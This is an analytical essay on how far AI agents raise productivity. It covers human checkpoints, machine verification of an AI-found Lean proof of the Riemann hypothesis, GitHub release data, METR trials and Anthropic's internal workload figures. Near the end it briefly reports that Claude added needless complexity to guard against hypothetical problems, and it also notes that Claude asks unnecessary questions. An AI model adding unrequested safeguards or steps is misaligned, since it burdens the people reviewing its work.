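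Even successful long tasks often contained checkpoints. OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months had involved at least one human intervention. If task size means the work an agent does between checkpoints, a task that would take a person six hours may have been two or three smaller tasks.

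### What a larger task leaves to the agent

With fewer checks, the agent also makes more of the choices. Liang's $10,000 app is an extreme case. If the owner doesn't mind how the app makes its $100,000 a year, the agent can make all the choices, and human time need not grow with the size of the project. Liang puts the protein-folding program AlphaFold and the optimisation of chip designs in this category, because the goal is complete and a computer can measure how well a result meets it.

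Most owners do care what the agent chooses, but they may not realize they object to something, such as a market they cannot support, until the agent proposes it. Liang thinks a general instruction is a shorter description of what the owner wants but leaves just as many preferences to settle.

More work is lost to these discoveries when tasks are larger. An owner who looks at the project every week can reject the choice of market before the agent has built much for it, while one who sees only the finished app may have to discard most of the work. A more reliable agent would not have prevented the loss unless it was also better at guessing what the owner would accept, because the agent made no mistake in the ordinary sense.

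One reason to place checks at important choices instead of at equal intervals is that half an hour spent on a plan can settle the market, the price and the legal limits. The agent can then work for days on things the owner has no opinion about. Claude Code already stops most often for choices. In Anthropic's study, 35% of the stops it made on its own were to offer the user a choice between approaches. Another 12% were to ask for missing passwords or access, which a person could usually provide before the work began.

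Claude also asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These questions could limit how much time people save by making tasks larger, but it is better for an agent to ask than to guess. Anthropic warns that Claude may still ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments.

### What people checked in the Riemann proof

A program that checks the result could reduce c, which larger tasks cannot do. Mathematics now has the clearest example. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, which he had found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. At ten seconds a line, one person would need more than twenty working years to read it.

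Volunteers certified the proof as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). They followed four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published nine days earlier in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), a blog post about how far to trust proofs written by AI.

Buzzard first asks whether the statement in the code means what mathematicians think it means. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is the one people wanted. Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false because it allows all the numbers to be zero.

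The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) points out that Alpöge therefore could not have worded it to suit the proof.

The remaining questions were mostly work for computers. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Someone wrote a short file containing only Mathlib's statement, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved that exact statement. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof.

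Using several checkers guards against a bug in any one of them, and Lean itself had recently had such a bug. Two of the checkers come with proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. The volunteers also ran the checkers on an exported copy of the proof so that any malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

Sutherland (2026) recorded many of these checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* on the day of release. They covered 175,187 files and confirmed that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. An extra axiom could let an author assume what needs proving. One independent checker went through the whole proof in under half an hour. Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran the checks with Claude Code, so an agent did part of the checking too.

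In the formula f/k + c, the reading time c was close to zero. People still had to decide which statement to test, which checkers to trust and whether the tests covered every way to cheat, but none of this would have taken much longer for a proof twice as long. The fixed work was also unusually small, because experts had vetted Mathlib's definitions before the proof existed, and other proofs can use the same definitions.

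This saving applies to finding out whether the theorem is true. KIberblick notes that nobody had yet understood the proof when the volunteers certified it, and the Lean and Mathlib communities hope mathematicians will explain its new ideas. Understanding the argument still takes time, and that time does depend on how long and strange it is.

Stating a theorem can also take much more work than it did here. According to Xena, a draft Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code that Mathlib does not yet contain. The company Axiom has a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the statement of that theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most difficult of them. He considers the proof itself the strongest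 evidence that the statement is right, since an attempt to prove a badly worded statement would probably have failed.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Six weeks before the Riemann proof, OpenAI released a much more varied collection of mathematics by an internal model, announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. About 45% of the 722 manuscripts came with Lean code, and someone has to read the arguments in the other 400 or so.

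OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. It revised another fourteen the same day and made more fixes later in October, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code. A proof checker catches this kind of error immediately, but a tired reader may miss it.

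Buzzard counted 290 theorems with Lean code and found that, for around 38 of them, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary in the paper. Someone who checked only that the code compiled would have wrongly thought that Lean had verified the main result.

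The difference in human time could still be very large. Suppose an expert needs half an hour to compare a Lean statement with its paper, and 20 hours to check a paper that has no code. The 290 statements would take 145 hours, or less than a month of full-time work. The 400 papers without code would take 8,000 hours, or about four years. These times are guesses, and some statements rest on definitions that would take days to check, but there would still be a gap even if the guesses were far off.

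In mid-November, Buzzard wrote that nobody had yet answered all four questions for many of the papers with code, although he had no reason to expect failures. Anyone with a powerful enough computer could answer them. Someone still has to decide that an easy check is worth doing, and when hundreds of results arrive on one day, even a small fixed amount of effort for each adds up.

### Work that lacks such a test

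Liang's model has a separate measure, v, for how much of a result a machine can check, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. Human effort per decision is then

ν(1 − 0.8v) + 0.05(1 − v) + 0.02

where ν is the share of novel decisions. The three terms represent novel decisions, checking and coordination. The formula leaves out the cost of correcting mistakes, so its ceilings are higher than those in Liang's simulations.

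| Novel decisions | Ceiling with no machine checking | Ceiling with full machine checking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 50 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 12.5 |
| 80% | 1.1 | 5.6 |

Full machine checking multiplies each ceiling by three to five. Most of the gain in the lower two rows comes from the factor 1 − 0.8v, which is based on the assumption that an agent with a test can settle 80% of novel decisions by trying things until one passes. That assumption contradicts Liang's argument elsewhere that a test doesn't reduce the work of specifying. If specifying takes as much work as before, full machine checking would raise the ceiling for work with 30% novelty only from 2.7 to 3.1.

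The version that applies depends on whether the person would accept anything that passes the test. Mathematicians who want to know if a theorem is true will accept any valid proof, so the agent can make thousands of new decisions without asking them. But the owner of the app would not accept everything that brings in $100,000. The test has to cover everything the person cares about, and tests outside mathematics rarely do.

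Software can be only partly checked by machine. A programmer can run the code, compare it with the previous version and review it before release, which is why Anthropic considers software unusually easy to supervise. But tests cover only the situations that someone thought to include, and a program can pass all of them while being confusing to use or hard to change. Agents also aren't necessarily good at work that can be tested. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 79% of the tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

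Anthropic expects that checking an agent's work in law, medicine and finance may take considerable effort. When checking takes the same expertise as doing the work, larger tasks save some of the fixed time spent on each check because fewer checks are needed, but an expert still has just as much to read. A lawyer can have a program confirm that every case cited in a brief exists, but still has to judge whether those cases support the argument.

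The results of other work come too late to help people decide how much to trust the agent's next proposal. A research team may need years to learn whether it chose a good direction, and a company may need as long to learn whether its strategy was sound. OpenAI found in September that high-level planning still made up a minimal share of what its researchers' agents produced.

METR recently tested AI models on judgments of this sort. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) connects such weaknesses to how developers train models. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and learns from its score, has driven gains in coding and mathematics because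 a computer can do the scoring. It is harder to use where success is vaguely defined or slow to appear.

Agents therefore tend to become reliable first at work that machines can already check. Someone who delegates a legal opinion or a research plan will probably face more mistakes and take longer to find each one, so both reasons for making tasks larger are weaker for such work.

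## How much of the gain in writing code reaches released software

GitHub records software work at every stage, so researchers can trace how much of a gain in writing code reaches released software. A developer writes lines of code in files and saves related changes together as a commit. One or more commits go into a pull request. From time to time, someone packages the whole project as a release, a numbered version for other people to use.

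Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 developers through these stages as they adopted three generations of AI tools. Autocomplete, from 2022, suggests code while a person types. Interactive agents, from 2025, edit files and run code while the developer watches. Autonomous agents take on a whole task and submit a pull request. Together, the tools raised commits by 180%, the number of projects a developer worked on by 50%, and releases by 30%. The percentage increase in releases was therefore about a sixth of the increase in commits.

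### How the study compared developers

People often take up a new tool at the start of a busy period, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the tool's effect by including work they were about to do anyway. Demirer and colleagues therefore used a matched event study. They paired each adopter with a developer who had not visibly adopted any of the tools, had made a similar number of commits over 11 weeks, and had submitted a pull request at the same point in the previous year. They then compared how each developer's activity changed.

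The comparison group comes from the year before, which avoids including developers who use AI without leaving a public trace. But anything else that raised output in 2025 and not in 2024 would look like an effect of the agents. The two groups' activity followed the same trend before adoption. Adopters then experimented heavily for a while, so the main results cover weeks 21 to 30.

| Increase in | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
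|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | No estimate | 30% |

The gains mostly shrink from one stage to the next, but autonomous agents increased pull requests more than commits, probably because they open pull requests themselves.

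### What the 180% and the 30% leave out

The 180% increase in commits includes the contribution of autonomous agents, but the 30% increase in releases does not, because the study could not isolate their contribution to releases. Excluding agents, commits rose by 145%, and about a fifth of that increase carried through to releases.

Adding the columns also assumes that each tool helps as much when developers already use the others. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. It compared software projects and found large gains only where an agent was the first visible AI tool, with minimal or short-lived gains where developers already used AI code editors.

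The percentages are averages that count every developer equally, however much they produce. Suppose one developer goes from one commit a week to two, and another from 100 to 110. The average increase is 55%, but total commits rise by only 11%. Interactive agents raised commits by 12% among the tenth of developers who had made the most commits, and had no detectable effect on releases among the tenth who had released the most. The total supply of software therefore probably rose by less than the averages.

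Releases are also hard to count. For each week, Demirer and colleagues counted the projects a developer had worked on in the past 12 weeks that put out at least one release that week. A project's second release in the same week adds nothing to the count, so the measure can miss some gains. It can also exaggerate them, because a developer who makes a single commit to someone else's busy project gets credit for that project's releases. Most developers had no releases before adoption, so this part of the study excludes them.

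The paper's most useful check is a comparison with developers who adopted Docker, a tool without AI that packages a program with everything it needs to run. They changed 183% more lines, made 23% more commits and had 12% more releases, a slightly larger gain in releases than with autocomplete. Gains evidently shrink between lines and releases even without AI, and part of the 20% gain in releases for interactive agents may reflect when people adopt tools. Subtracting Docker's effect, as Demirer and colleagues do for commits, would leave about 8% for releases. That probably subtracts too much, because Docker may itself help people release software.

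### Weak links

Economists explain that a large gain in one task can produce a small gain overall because, when every task is necessary, the scarcest one limits the result. In 1993 Michael Kremer named this idea after the O-rings of the space shuttle Challenger, rubber seals whose failure destroyed the whole vehicle. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

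Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) applies this argument to software, which makes up about 2% of the US economy. Even if software were free and unlimited, people would still have to produce the other 98%. In one of Jones's illustrative calculations, AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and output rises by 19%.

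A weak link limits output only until someone automates it. Jones and Tonetti (2026) simulated two futures in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* If AI continues the broad pattern of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060, but only after the last weak links have been automated.

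### The pass-through formula

Demirer and colleagues apply the argument to the stages of a single production process. In their model, each stage combines the previous stage's output with effort at that stage. For example, a developer turns lines of code into a working file by deciding which lines belong there and checking that they fit. AI can make that effort more productive or do part of the work, but AI output that needs review does not count until a person has reviewed it.

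If the earlier stage's output is multiplied by A, the next stage's output is multiplied by

[qA^r + (1 − q)]^(1/r), where r = (e − 1)/e

A is the upstream gain, so A = 3 means three times as much code arrives. The weight of upstream output, q, measures how strongly a stage's output responds to a small increase in what it receives. If q is 0.75, 1% more code leads to about 0.75% more output.

The elasticity of substitution, e, describes how well extra code can make up for a shortage of effort at the next stage. When e is close to zero, more of either is useless without more of the other. When e is very large, enough code can replace the effort entirely. The gain in released software from extra code has a ceiling only if e is below 1.

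At e = 0.5, r is −1 and the formula becomes

1/((1 − q) + q/A)

This has the form of Amdahl's law, with 1 − q as the serial fraction and A as the number of workers. Its ceiling is 1/(1 − q). At e = 0.25, the ceiling is instead the cube root of 1/(1 − q).

| Weight of upstream output (q) | Ceiling if e = 0.25 | Ceiling if e = 0.5 | Ceiling if e = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.26 | 2 | 8 |
| 0.75 | 1.59 | 4 | 64 |
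| 0.9 | 2.15 | 10 | 1,000 |

The formula gives Jones's figure of 19% when upstream output is unlimited, q is 0.5 and e is 0.2. Small changes in e have a large effect on the result, particularly when q is high.

### What the fitted values imply

Demirer and colleagues estimated q and e from autocomplete alone, because it affects only the writing of lines. They assumed both numbers are the same at every stage and found that values of about q = 0.75 and e = 0.25 fit best. Applying the formula five times in a row, from lines to releases, gives a 9% rise in releases, close to the measured 10%.

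With these values, writing lines infinitely fast would raise releases by only 9.5%. Interactive agents raised them by 20%, so if the model is right, they must also have helped at later stages. A gain closer to the release has fewer remaining stages in which to shrink, so in the model an unlimited supply of pull requests could raise releases by up to 32%.

The fit is weak evidence for the exact value of e, since it uses two adjustable numbers to match five results from one tool. Setting e to 0.5 with the best-fitting q (about 0.56) gives output predictions that are typically 6% off, compared with 4% at e = 0.25. Neither value of e matches every stage within the margin of error. Demirer and colleagues call the exercise suggestive and do not claim to have identified the real production process.

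### Why the ceiling is lower than Amdahl's

At q = 0.9 and e = 0.25, the ceiling is about 2.2, compared with 10 under Amdahl's law. The difference comes from what happens to the time people save.

Suppose a developer spends 36 hours a week writing code and 4 hours checking it, and writing then becomes instant. Under Amdahl's law, the developer now spends all 40 hours checking and finishes ten times as much code.

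In the pass-through formula, checking takes 4 hours no matter how much code there is. If e were zero, extra code would not raise output. At e = 0.25, unlimited code makes those 4 hours at most 2.15 times as productive, perhaps because the developer can choose the best of many versions.

If the developer also moved the other 36 hours to checking, output would rise another tenfold, to 21.5 times its original level. The ceiling at e = 0.25 is therefore higher than Amdahl's when developers can reallocate their time, because his law assumes that each finished piece needs a fixed amount of checking, while here plentiful code can replace a little of that checking. The low ceiling in the paper depends on people not changing how they spend their time.

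In practice developers would shift their effort, as Chen and Stratton saw firms do, and Demirer and colleagues call the assumption that they wouldn't a significant simplification. But 21.5 is not a forecast either, because the estimate of 0.25 assumes that nobody changed how they divided their time. To estimate e without that assumption, researchers would need data on how developers spent their time.

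### Converting the results to Amdahl's law

The computer scientist Murat Demirbas (2026) applied Amdahl's law to the paper's results in a blog post of the same title. Demirbas took the rise in commits as the speedup of the accelerated part and the rise in releases as the speedup of the whole, then solved for the share of the work that was accelerated.

| Tools | Commits | Releases | Accelerated share |
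|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 1.36 times | 1.10 times | 35.0% |
| Interactive agents | 2.09 times | 1.20 times | 32.2% |
| All three generations | 2.80 times | 1.30 times | 35.9% |

If agents can speed up only about 35% of the work, the overall speedup is at most roughly 1.5 times, however fast the agents become. Demirbas finds this plausible because developers tend to say they spend 20% to 40% of their week writing code. *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* cites a similar estimate by the consultancy Bain, that writing and testing code takes up 25% to 35% of the development cycle.

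The calculation cannot test whether Amdahl's law applies, because it produces an accelerated share whenever releases rise by less than commits. Only agreement between the tools counts as evidence, and there is less agreement than appears from the table. The last row adds up the effects of separate tools, so it is not an independent result, and it is also affected by the gap in the data on autonomous agents. Leaving those agents out of both totals raises the share to 39%.

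The margin of error is also wide. For autocomplete, the 95% range for the rise in releases is about 2% to 18%, which corresponds to an accelerated share of 8% to 58%. For individual products, the same calculation gives a share of 34% for Claude Code, 4% for GitHub's interactive agent and less than 1% for OpenAI's Codex.

The result also depends on using commits as the starting point.

| Stage used as the accelerated part | Share for autocomplete | Share for interactive agents |
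|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 13% | 19% |
| Commits | 35% | 32% |
| Pull requests | 93% | 43% |

A rise in commits per week is not the same as a speedup. If every release needed the same number of commits, as in a fixed job, commits and releases would rise by the same percentage. With interactive agents, commits per release instead rose by about three-quarters. The commits may be smaller or less useful, they may be waiting for a later release, or each release may contain more. Under Amdahl's law, all of these count as lost time, although in the last case users would get more software.

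A ceiling of 1.5 is therefore reasonable for tools that speed up only coding. It is of little use for agents that also write tests, review changes or prepare releases, since they would speed up a larger share of the work.

### More new apps, but no more use of them

After software is released, somebody still has to use it. Demirer and colleagues looked at four marketplaces up to May 2026.

| Marketplace | New products a month before | New products a month in spring 2026 |
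|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000 to 50,000 (2023 to early 2025) | About 100,000 |
| Google Play | 42,000 (January 2025) | About 60,000 |
| Chrome Web Store | 5,000 (2023) | About 13,000 |

The rise on Google Play reversed a long decline from more than 120,000 a month in mid-2020. The Chrome figure began rising in 2024, before agents were common. SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs, showed no acceleration.

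Total use of new apps did not rise with their number. The economists added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps attracted in their first three months. The totals stayed roughly flat on Apple and Google and fell on Chrome, where they had already been falling. Through 2025, the share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings also rose from about 79% to 86%, and the share of new Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

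Demirer and colleagues conclude at one point that this rules out a benefit from better matching, in which people switch to a new app that suits them better without using more apps in total. Elsewhere they say only that the data do not strongly support such a benefit. The evidence is too weak to rule it out. On Apple's store, the share of apps that attracted enough users to get ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%. If it was still near 14% in spring 2026, when at least twice as many apps were arriving, more apps were reaching ten ratings each month than before.

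Ratings and downloads are also rough measures of value, and three months may be too short for a good app to become known. The marketplaces exclude software that companies write for themselves and personal programs that people never publish. Agents could be adding value there without affecting these figures.

### Review, demand or quality

*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) attributes the shrinking gains to a bottleneck that has moved from writing code to the stages after it. Review by colleagues can explain at most part of the loss, although Chen and Stratton's records do show changes waiting longer for approval. With autocomplete, the gain fell from 36% at commits to 11% at pull requests, before any colleague had formally reviewed the code, and then hardly changed on the way to release. With interactive agents, it fell from 109% to 65% before submission and from 65% to 20% afterwards. Review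 could account for much of the later fall, though the study did not measure how long review took. The earlier fall may have come from developers checking their own code, or from their using more commits to do the same work.

Poor quality is another possibility. According to *Beyond Code Generation*, the software research programme DORA found in 2025 that organisations using AI delivered changes faster but less reliably, although it could not establish that AI was the cause. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) summarises earlier research in which agents wrote many changes that projects could accept, but may also have strained reviewers and made the projects more complex. Chen and Stratton, however, found no significant change in bug reports. Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads.

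Weak demand would produce similar figures even if the code were excellent and review instant. A maintainer who releases a new version every month may add more to each version without releasing more often. People also have limited time to try new apps, and search rankings can show only a few at the top. Demirer and colleagues say that their market data cannot separate weak demand from low quality.

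A company deciding what to improve needs to know which explanation applies. Faster review will bring more releases if finished changes are waiting for approval, but if customers already have as many apps as they want, it will mostly add apps that nobody opens.

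## How much human time agent work now takes

Counts of commits and releases measure what people produce with agents, but not how many hours they put in themselves. If every hour of agent work needed the same amount of human time, adding agents would soon stop helping. That amount can fall because the work needs less checking, in which case people lose nothing by spending less time on it, or because people check less than they should, which leaves mistakes for someone else to find.

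### METR's trial and its follow-up

In the first careful measurement, in early 2025, METR asked 16 experienced open-source developers to complete 246 real tasks and randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The blogger Dubach reports that the developers took 19% longer with AI but believed they had been 20% faster. This result applies to the tools of early 2025, and it covers the time to finish a task, not the time spent specifying and checking.

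METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) calls the data an unreliable signal of how much AI now helps. METR (2026) estimates that developers from the original trial took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and that new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). These estimates correspond to speedups of 1.22 and 1.04, and neither interval rules out a slowdown. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, objected to posts that presented the 18% as a new finding.

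The design had stopped working because it required developers to do some tasks without AI, and many were no longer willing to. Some who did take part withheld tasks they expected AI to speed up. The experiment therefore missed many of the developers and tasks that AI would have sped up most, and METR thinks the true speedup could be much higher.

An outside reanalysis supports this explanation. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If developers held back many such tasks, the measured average speedup would be too low.

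METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) adds that many developers now work on several tasks at once, which makes it harder to measure how long each one takes. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand, and a developer with three agents works on three such tasks at once and finishes them all in 90 minutes. Each task took 50% longer from start to finish, but the developer spent an average of only half an hour per task.

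### Estimating human time from transcripts

METR then tried a cheaper method that accounts for people running several agents at once. It analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the successful parts by hand. Failed and abandoned work counted as zero, as did setting up and managing agents, since that work wouldn't exist without the agents.

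METR measured the time people spent with AI by adding up the ten-minute periods in which a person typed at least one message, counting each period once even if the person was using several sessions. Dividing the time the work would have taken without AI by this total gives a ratio close to T/H, the ceiling on speedup, because the total excludes long stretches in which agents work alone.

Time savings per person ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to a factor of 13. Work that would have taken an engineer an hour took between about five and 40 minutes of human time.

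The person with the highest figure averaged at least 2.3 main agents at once, compared with 1.05 to 1.5 for the others. METR could not establish that running more agents caused the difference. Part of the link also comes from how the method counts time. A person who writes to one agent every ten minutes for an hour is counted as working the full hour, even if they spend most of it waiting. If they write to three agents in the same ten-minute periods, the count is still one hour, but the agents could produce three times as much work.

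METR regards the figures as a soft upper limit on the gain in productivity, for several reasons:

- The model usually gave longer times than people did in the 34 cases METR used to check it, and its estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of theirs.
- When several staff members estimated their own savings for a few days, every answer was below the calculated figure.
- One person would not have done 3.5 of eight sampled pull requests without AI, and that work made up about 47% of the time that the person's sampled tasks would have taken by hand.

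These figures also undercount human time. If someone reads code for half an hour before typing a reply, the method may count only ten minutes, so it misses most of the careful checking that could limit the speedup.

People also do work other than coding. In METR's example, a researcher spends four hours coding with a fourfold time saving and four hours in meetings, for an overall speedup of 2.5. This is Gustafson's scaled speedup, because the researcher now does 16 hours' worth of coding in those four hours. If the researcher did only the original four hours' worth, the day would shrink from eight hours to five, a speedup of 1.6.

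### Six agent hours for every employee hour

Data from seven people over one month cannot show how human time changes as agents do more. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied a whole company over a longer period in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. They work for Anthropic, which makes the agents and has not released the underlying data.

The most detailed summary, Park's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), is in Korean. According to Park, the study combined employment records, logs of AI use, output measures for each kind of job, surveys, Slack messages, calendars, hiring records and interviews with 17 employees.

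By August 2026, agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked, and 19 hours for every hour in the research organisation. The figures cover only interactive sessions that employees started themselves, and they add up the hours of subagents working in parallel. They assume a 40-hour week for each employee. Waits of more than 30 minutes are excluded, but some shorter ones may be included.

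Anthropic's employees run six hours of agent work for every hour they work themselves, so they could give each agent hour at most ten minutes, even if they did nothing else. In the research organisation, the limit is just over three minutes. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users in general average 20 hours a week with the tool. If Anthropic's employees spent that long with agents, they would give each agent hour five minutes.

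Agent hours had first overtaken employee hours in March, when the same limit was 60 minutes. This doesn't prove that human time per agent hour fell. Employees might have spent five minutes on each agent hour in both months, but worked with agents for more of their week in August. If so, the time they spent with agents could double only once more before it filled the week.

Output per person is better evidence of a fall. Engineers made 5.1 times as many commits each as in December 2025. If they worked the same hours, each commit took about a fifth as much of their time. They probably had less time for coding, since technical staff who do not manage anyone spent 16% more time in meetings than a year earlier.

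Commits are a poor measure of finished work. Demirer and colleagues found that commits rose far more than releases when developers adopted agents. Anthropic also tripled in size within a year, so its tools were not the only thing that changed.

To separate the effect of agents from that growth, Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who adopted agents with 74 who did not. They counted adoption from the first month in which someone used at least five agent sessions. They controlled for lasting differences between people and for changes that affected everyone in a given month. Park reports that adopters added much more code afterwards. According to Park, the researchers acknowledge that people did not adopt agents at random, so busy periods could explain part of the rise.

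Anthropic's staff described a different way of working a year earlier. In August 2025, more than half of the engineers and researchers who answered Anthropic's survey said they could fully delegate no more than 20% of their work. Interventions per session were already falling by the end of that year.

### What it costs to keep an agent waiting

Agents spent about 80% of elapsed session time waiting for a person, according to the Fortune article *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention is now the bottleneck for agents' output.

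The 80% shows that people respond more slowly than agents work, but not that output has reached a limit. In the earlier example, each task needs 15 minutes from a person and an hour from an agent, so five agents are enough to reach the limit of four tasks an hour. With twenty agents, each would work for an hour and then wait four hours for the person to finish checking its work. The agents would be idle 80% of the time, but the person would still finish four tasks an hour.

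Someone with a single agent could produce the same 80% by reading for four minutes after every minute of agent work, or by getting an answer in 12 minutes and spending the next 48 in a meeting. Another agent would add nothing in the first case, because the person is already reading all day, but it might help in the second.

A model does no computing while it waits for a reply, so a company does not lose money on an idle agent as it would on an idle employee. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) notes that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

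Delay matters more when the waiting task is urgent. One Anthropic engineer compared agents to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as with a bleeding finger. If agents cannot indicate which questions are urgent, a serious problem may wait while someone answers a trivial one. Clearer signals of urgency would shorten the wait for serious problems without requiring more human time.

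Employees are already building tools for this. Wilmers and colleagues call it "meta-work", which includes planning work for agents, monitoring them and having one agent review another. Its share of interactive sessions rose from 10% to 22% and was highest in infrastructure teams, at 29%. An automatic classifier estimated these figures from one-line summaries of 2,000 chats, so they are shares of sessions rather than hours.

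If all sessions took equally long, the share of time left for direct work would have fallen from 90% to 78%, a small loss compared with a fivefold rise in commits. Some meta-work should also save time later, because a good monitoring page or set of instructions can serve hundreds of tasks.

### More output than anyone can read

Wilmers and colleagues estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents write in a week. They assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute and 0.75 words per token, the unit in which language models produce text. Hochstein gives the results by department.

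| Department | Hours to read a week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

A week has 168 hours, so engineers and researchers cannot read all of the output. An engineer who read for 40 hours would get through 9% of it, and one who read for ten hours would get through 2.4%.

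The estimate doesn't measure how much checking the work needs. Agents write progress notes and early drafts that nobody has to read, and a person can judge some results by running a program or looking at a chart. But reading code carefully is much slower than 250 words a minute.

Output rose anyway, so the need to read everything cannot be what limits it. The ceiling T/H depends on how thoroughly people check. Suppose the 100-hour job needs two hours of specifying and eight hours to read all of the agents' work. The ceiling is 10 if the person reads everything, about 17 if they read half, about 36 if they read a tenth, and 50 if they read nothing. Amdahl's law does not determine how much checking is enough.

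### Thirty thousand changes a day

*Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a different bottleneck in infrastructure built for people, such as the systems that store, combine and test code. The company reports that it merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day in September, and that it replaced its source control system to keep up.

The September figure may come from the busiest days. Willison (2026) writes in a blog post that the company's chart shows about 17,000 changes a day in early September and a peak of 30,401 on 9 September. Measured from May to early September, the rise is nearly sevenfold rather than twelvefold.

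Anthropic has more than 3,500 employees. If each of them, including lawyers and salespeople, spent an hour a day on review, they would have about seven minutes per change on a day with 30,000 changes. That is enough time to review a small correction, but not to read thousands of lines closely.

If human review had already capped the number of changes, better infrastructure could not have raised it. Anthropic says removing each bottleneck immediately leads to more code, which suggests people had not reached their limit, at least with the amount of checking they were doing. But the company also introduced a new code review system over the summer, and Willison suspects more capable models were a key reason for the growth. Engineers may also have begun splitting their work into smaller changes.

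Lee (2026) points out in *The Gaps Agent-Scale Engineering Just Exposed* that a rise in merged changes doesn't show how much human effort went into them. Machines do some of the review. Anthropic extensively uses adversarial review, in which a model looks for flaws in code, but skilled engineers had to stop Claude from adding needless complexity to guard against hypothetical problems. In Lee's example, an automated reviewer raises ten concerns and only three lead to useful corrections, but someone still has to consider the other seven.

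### Needing less checking or doing less

Engineers who read a small part of their agents' work may be skipping only what is safe to skip, perhaps because tests have already covered it or a mistake would be easy to reverse. They may also be too busy to read work they should check. Human time falls and output rises in both cases, so only the quality of the finished work can show which is happening.

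Wilmers and colleagues compared agent-written and handwritten code that the same person had committed to the same directory in the same month. They measured how much of it was deleted within 90 days, how much was deleted to fix a bug, and how often changes were explicitly reverted. They also counted signs of unfinished or unreliable work, such as notes to fix something later and tests that pass only some of the time.

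Park reports no difference between agents and people in how much of their code was deleted or reverted. This is evidence that less checking was needed, because careless approval of bad code should have led to more repairs. But it is not conclusive, because someone has to find a mistake before anyone can delete it. If nobody reads the code, a security flaw or a confusing design can easily survive for 90 days.

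The comparison could also miss a general decline. If busy reviewers became less careful with all code, agents' and people's work would both get worse, and the difference between them would stay the same. People also choose what to delegate. In the 2025 survey, Anthropic's staff preferred to give Claude work that was easy to verify and kept most design decisions for themselves. If agents still get the easier work, they should have fewer deletions than people, not the same number.

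Producing more code can lead to more mistakes even if the error rate stays the same. If 2% of lines are faulty, an engineer who goes from 1,000 lines to 5,000 adds 100 faulty lines instead of 20. Customers notice the number of failures, and somebody has to spend time on each.

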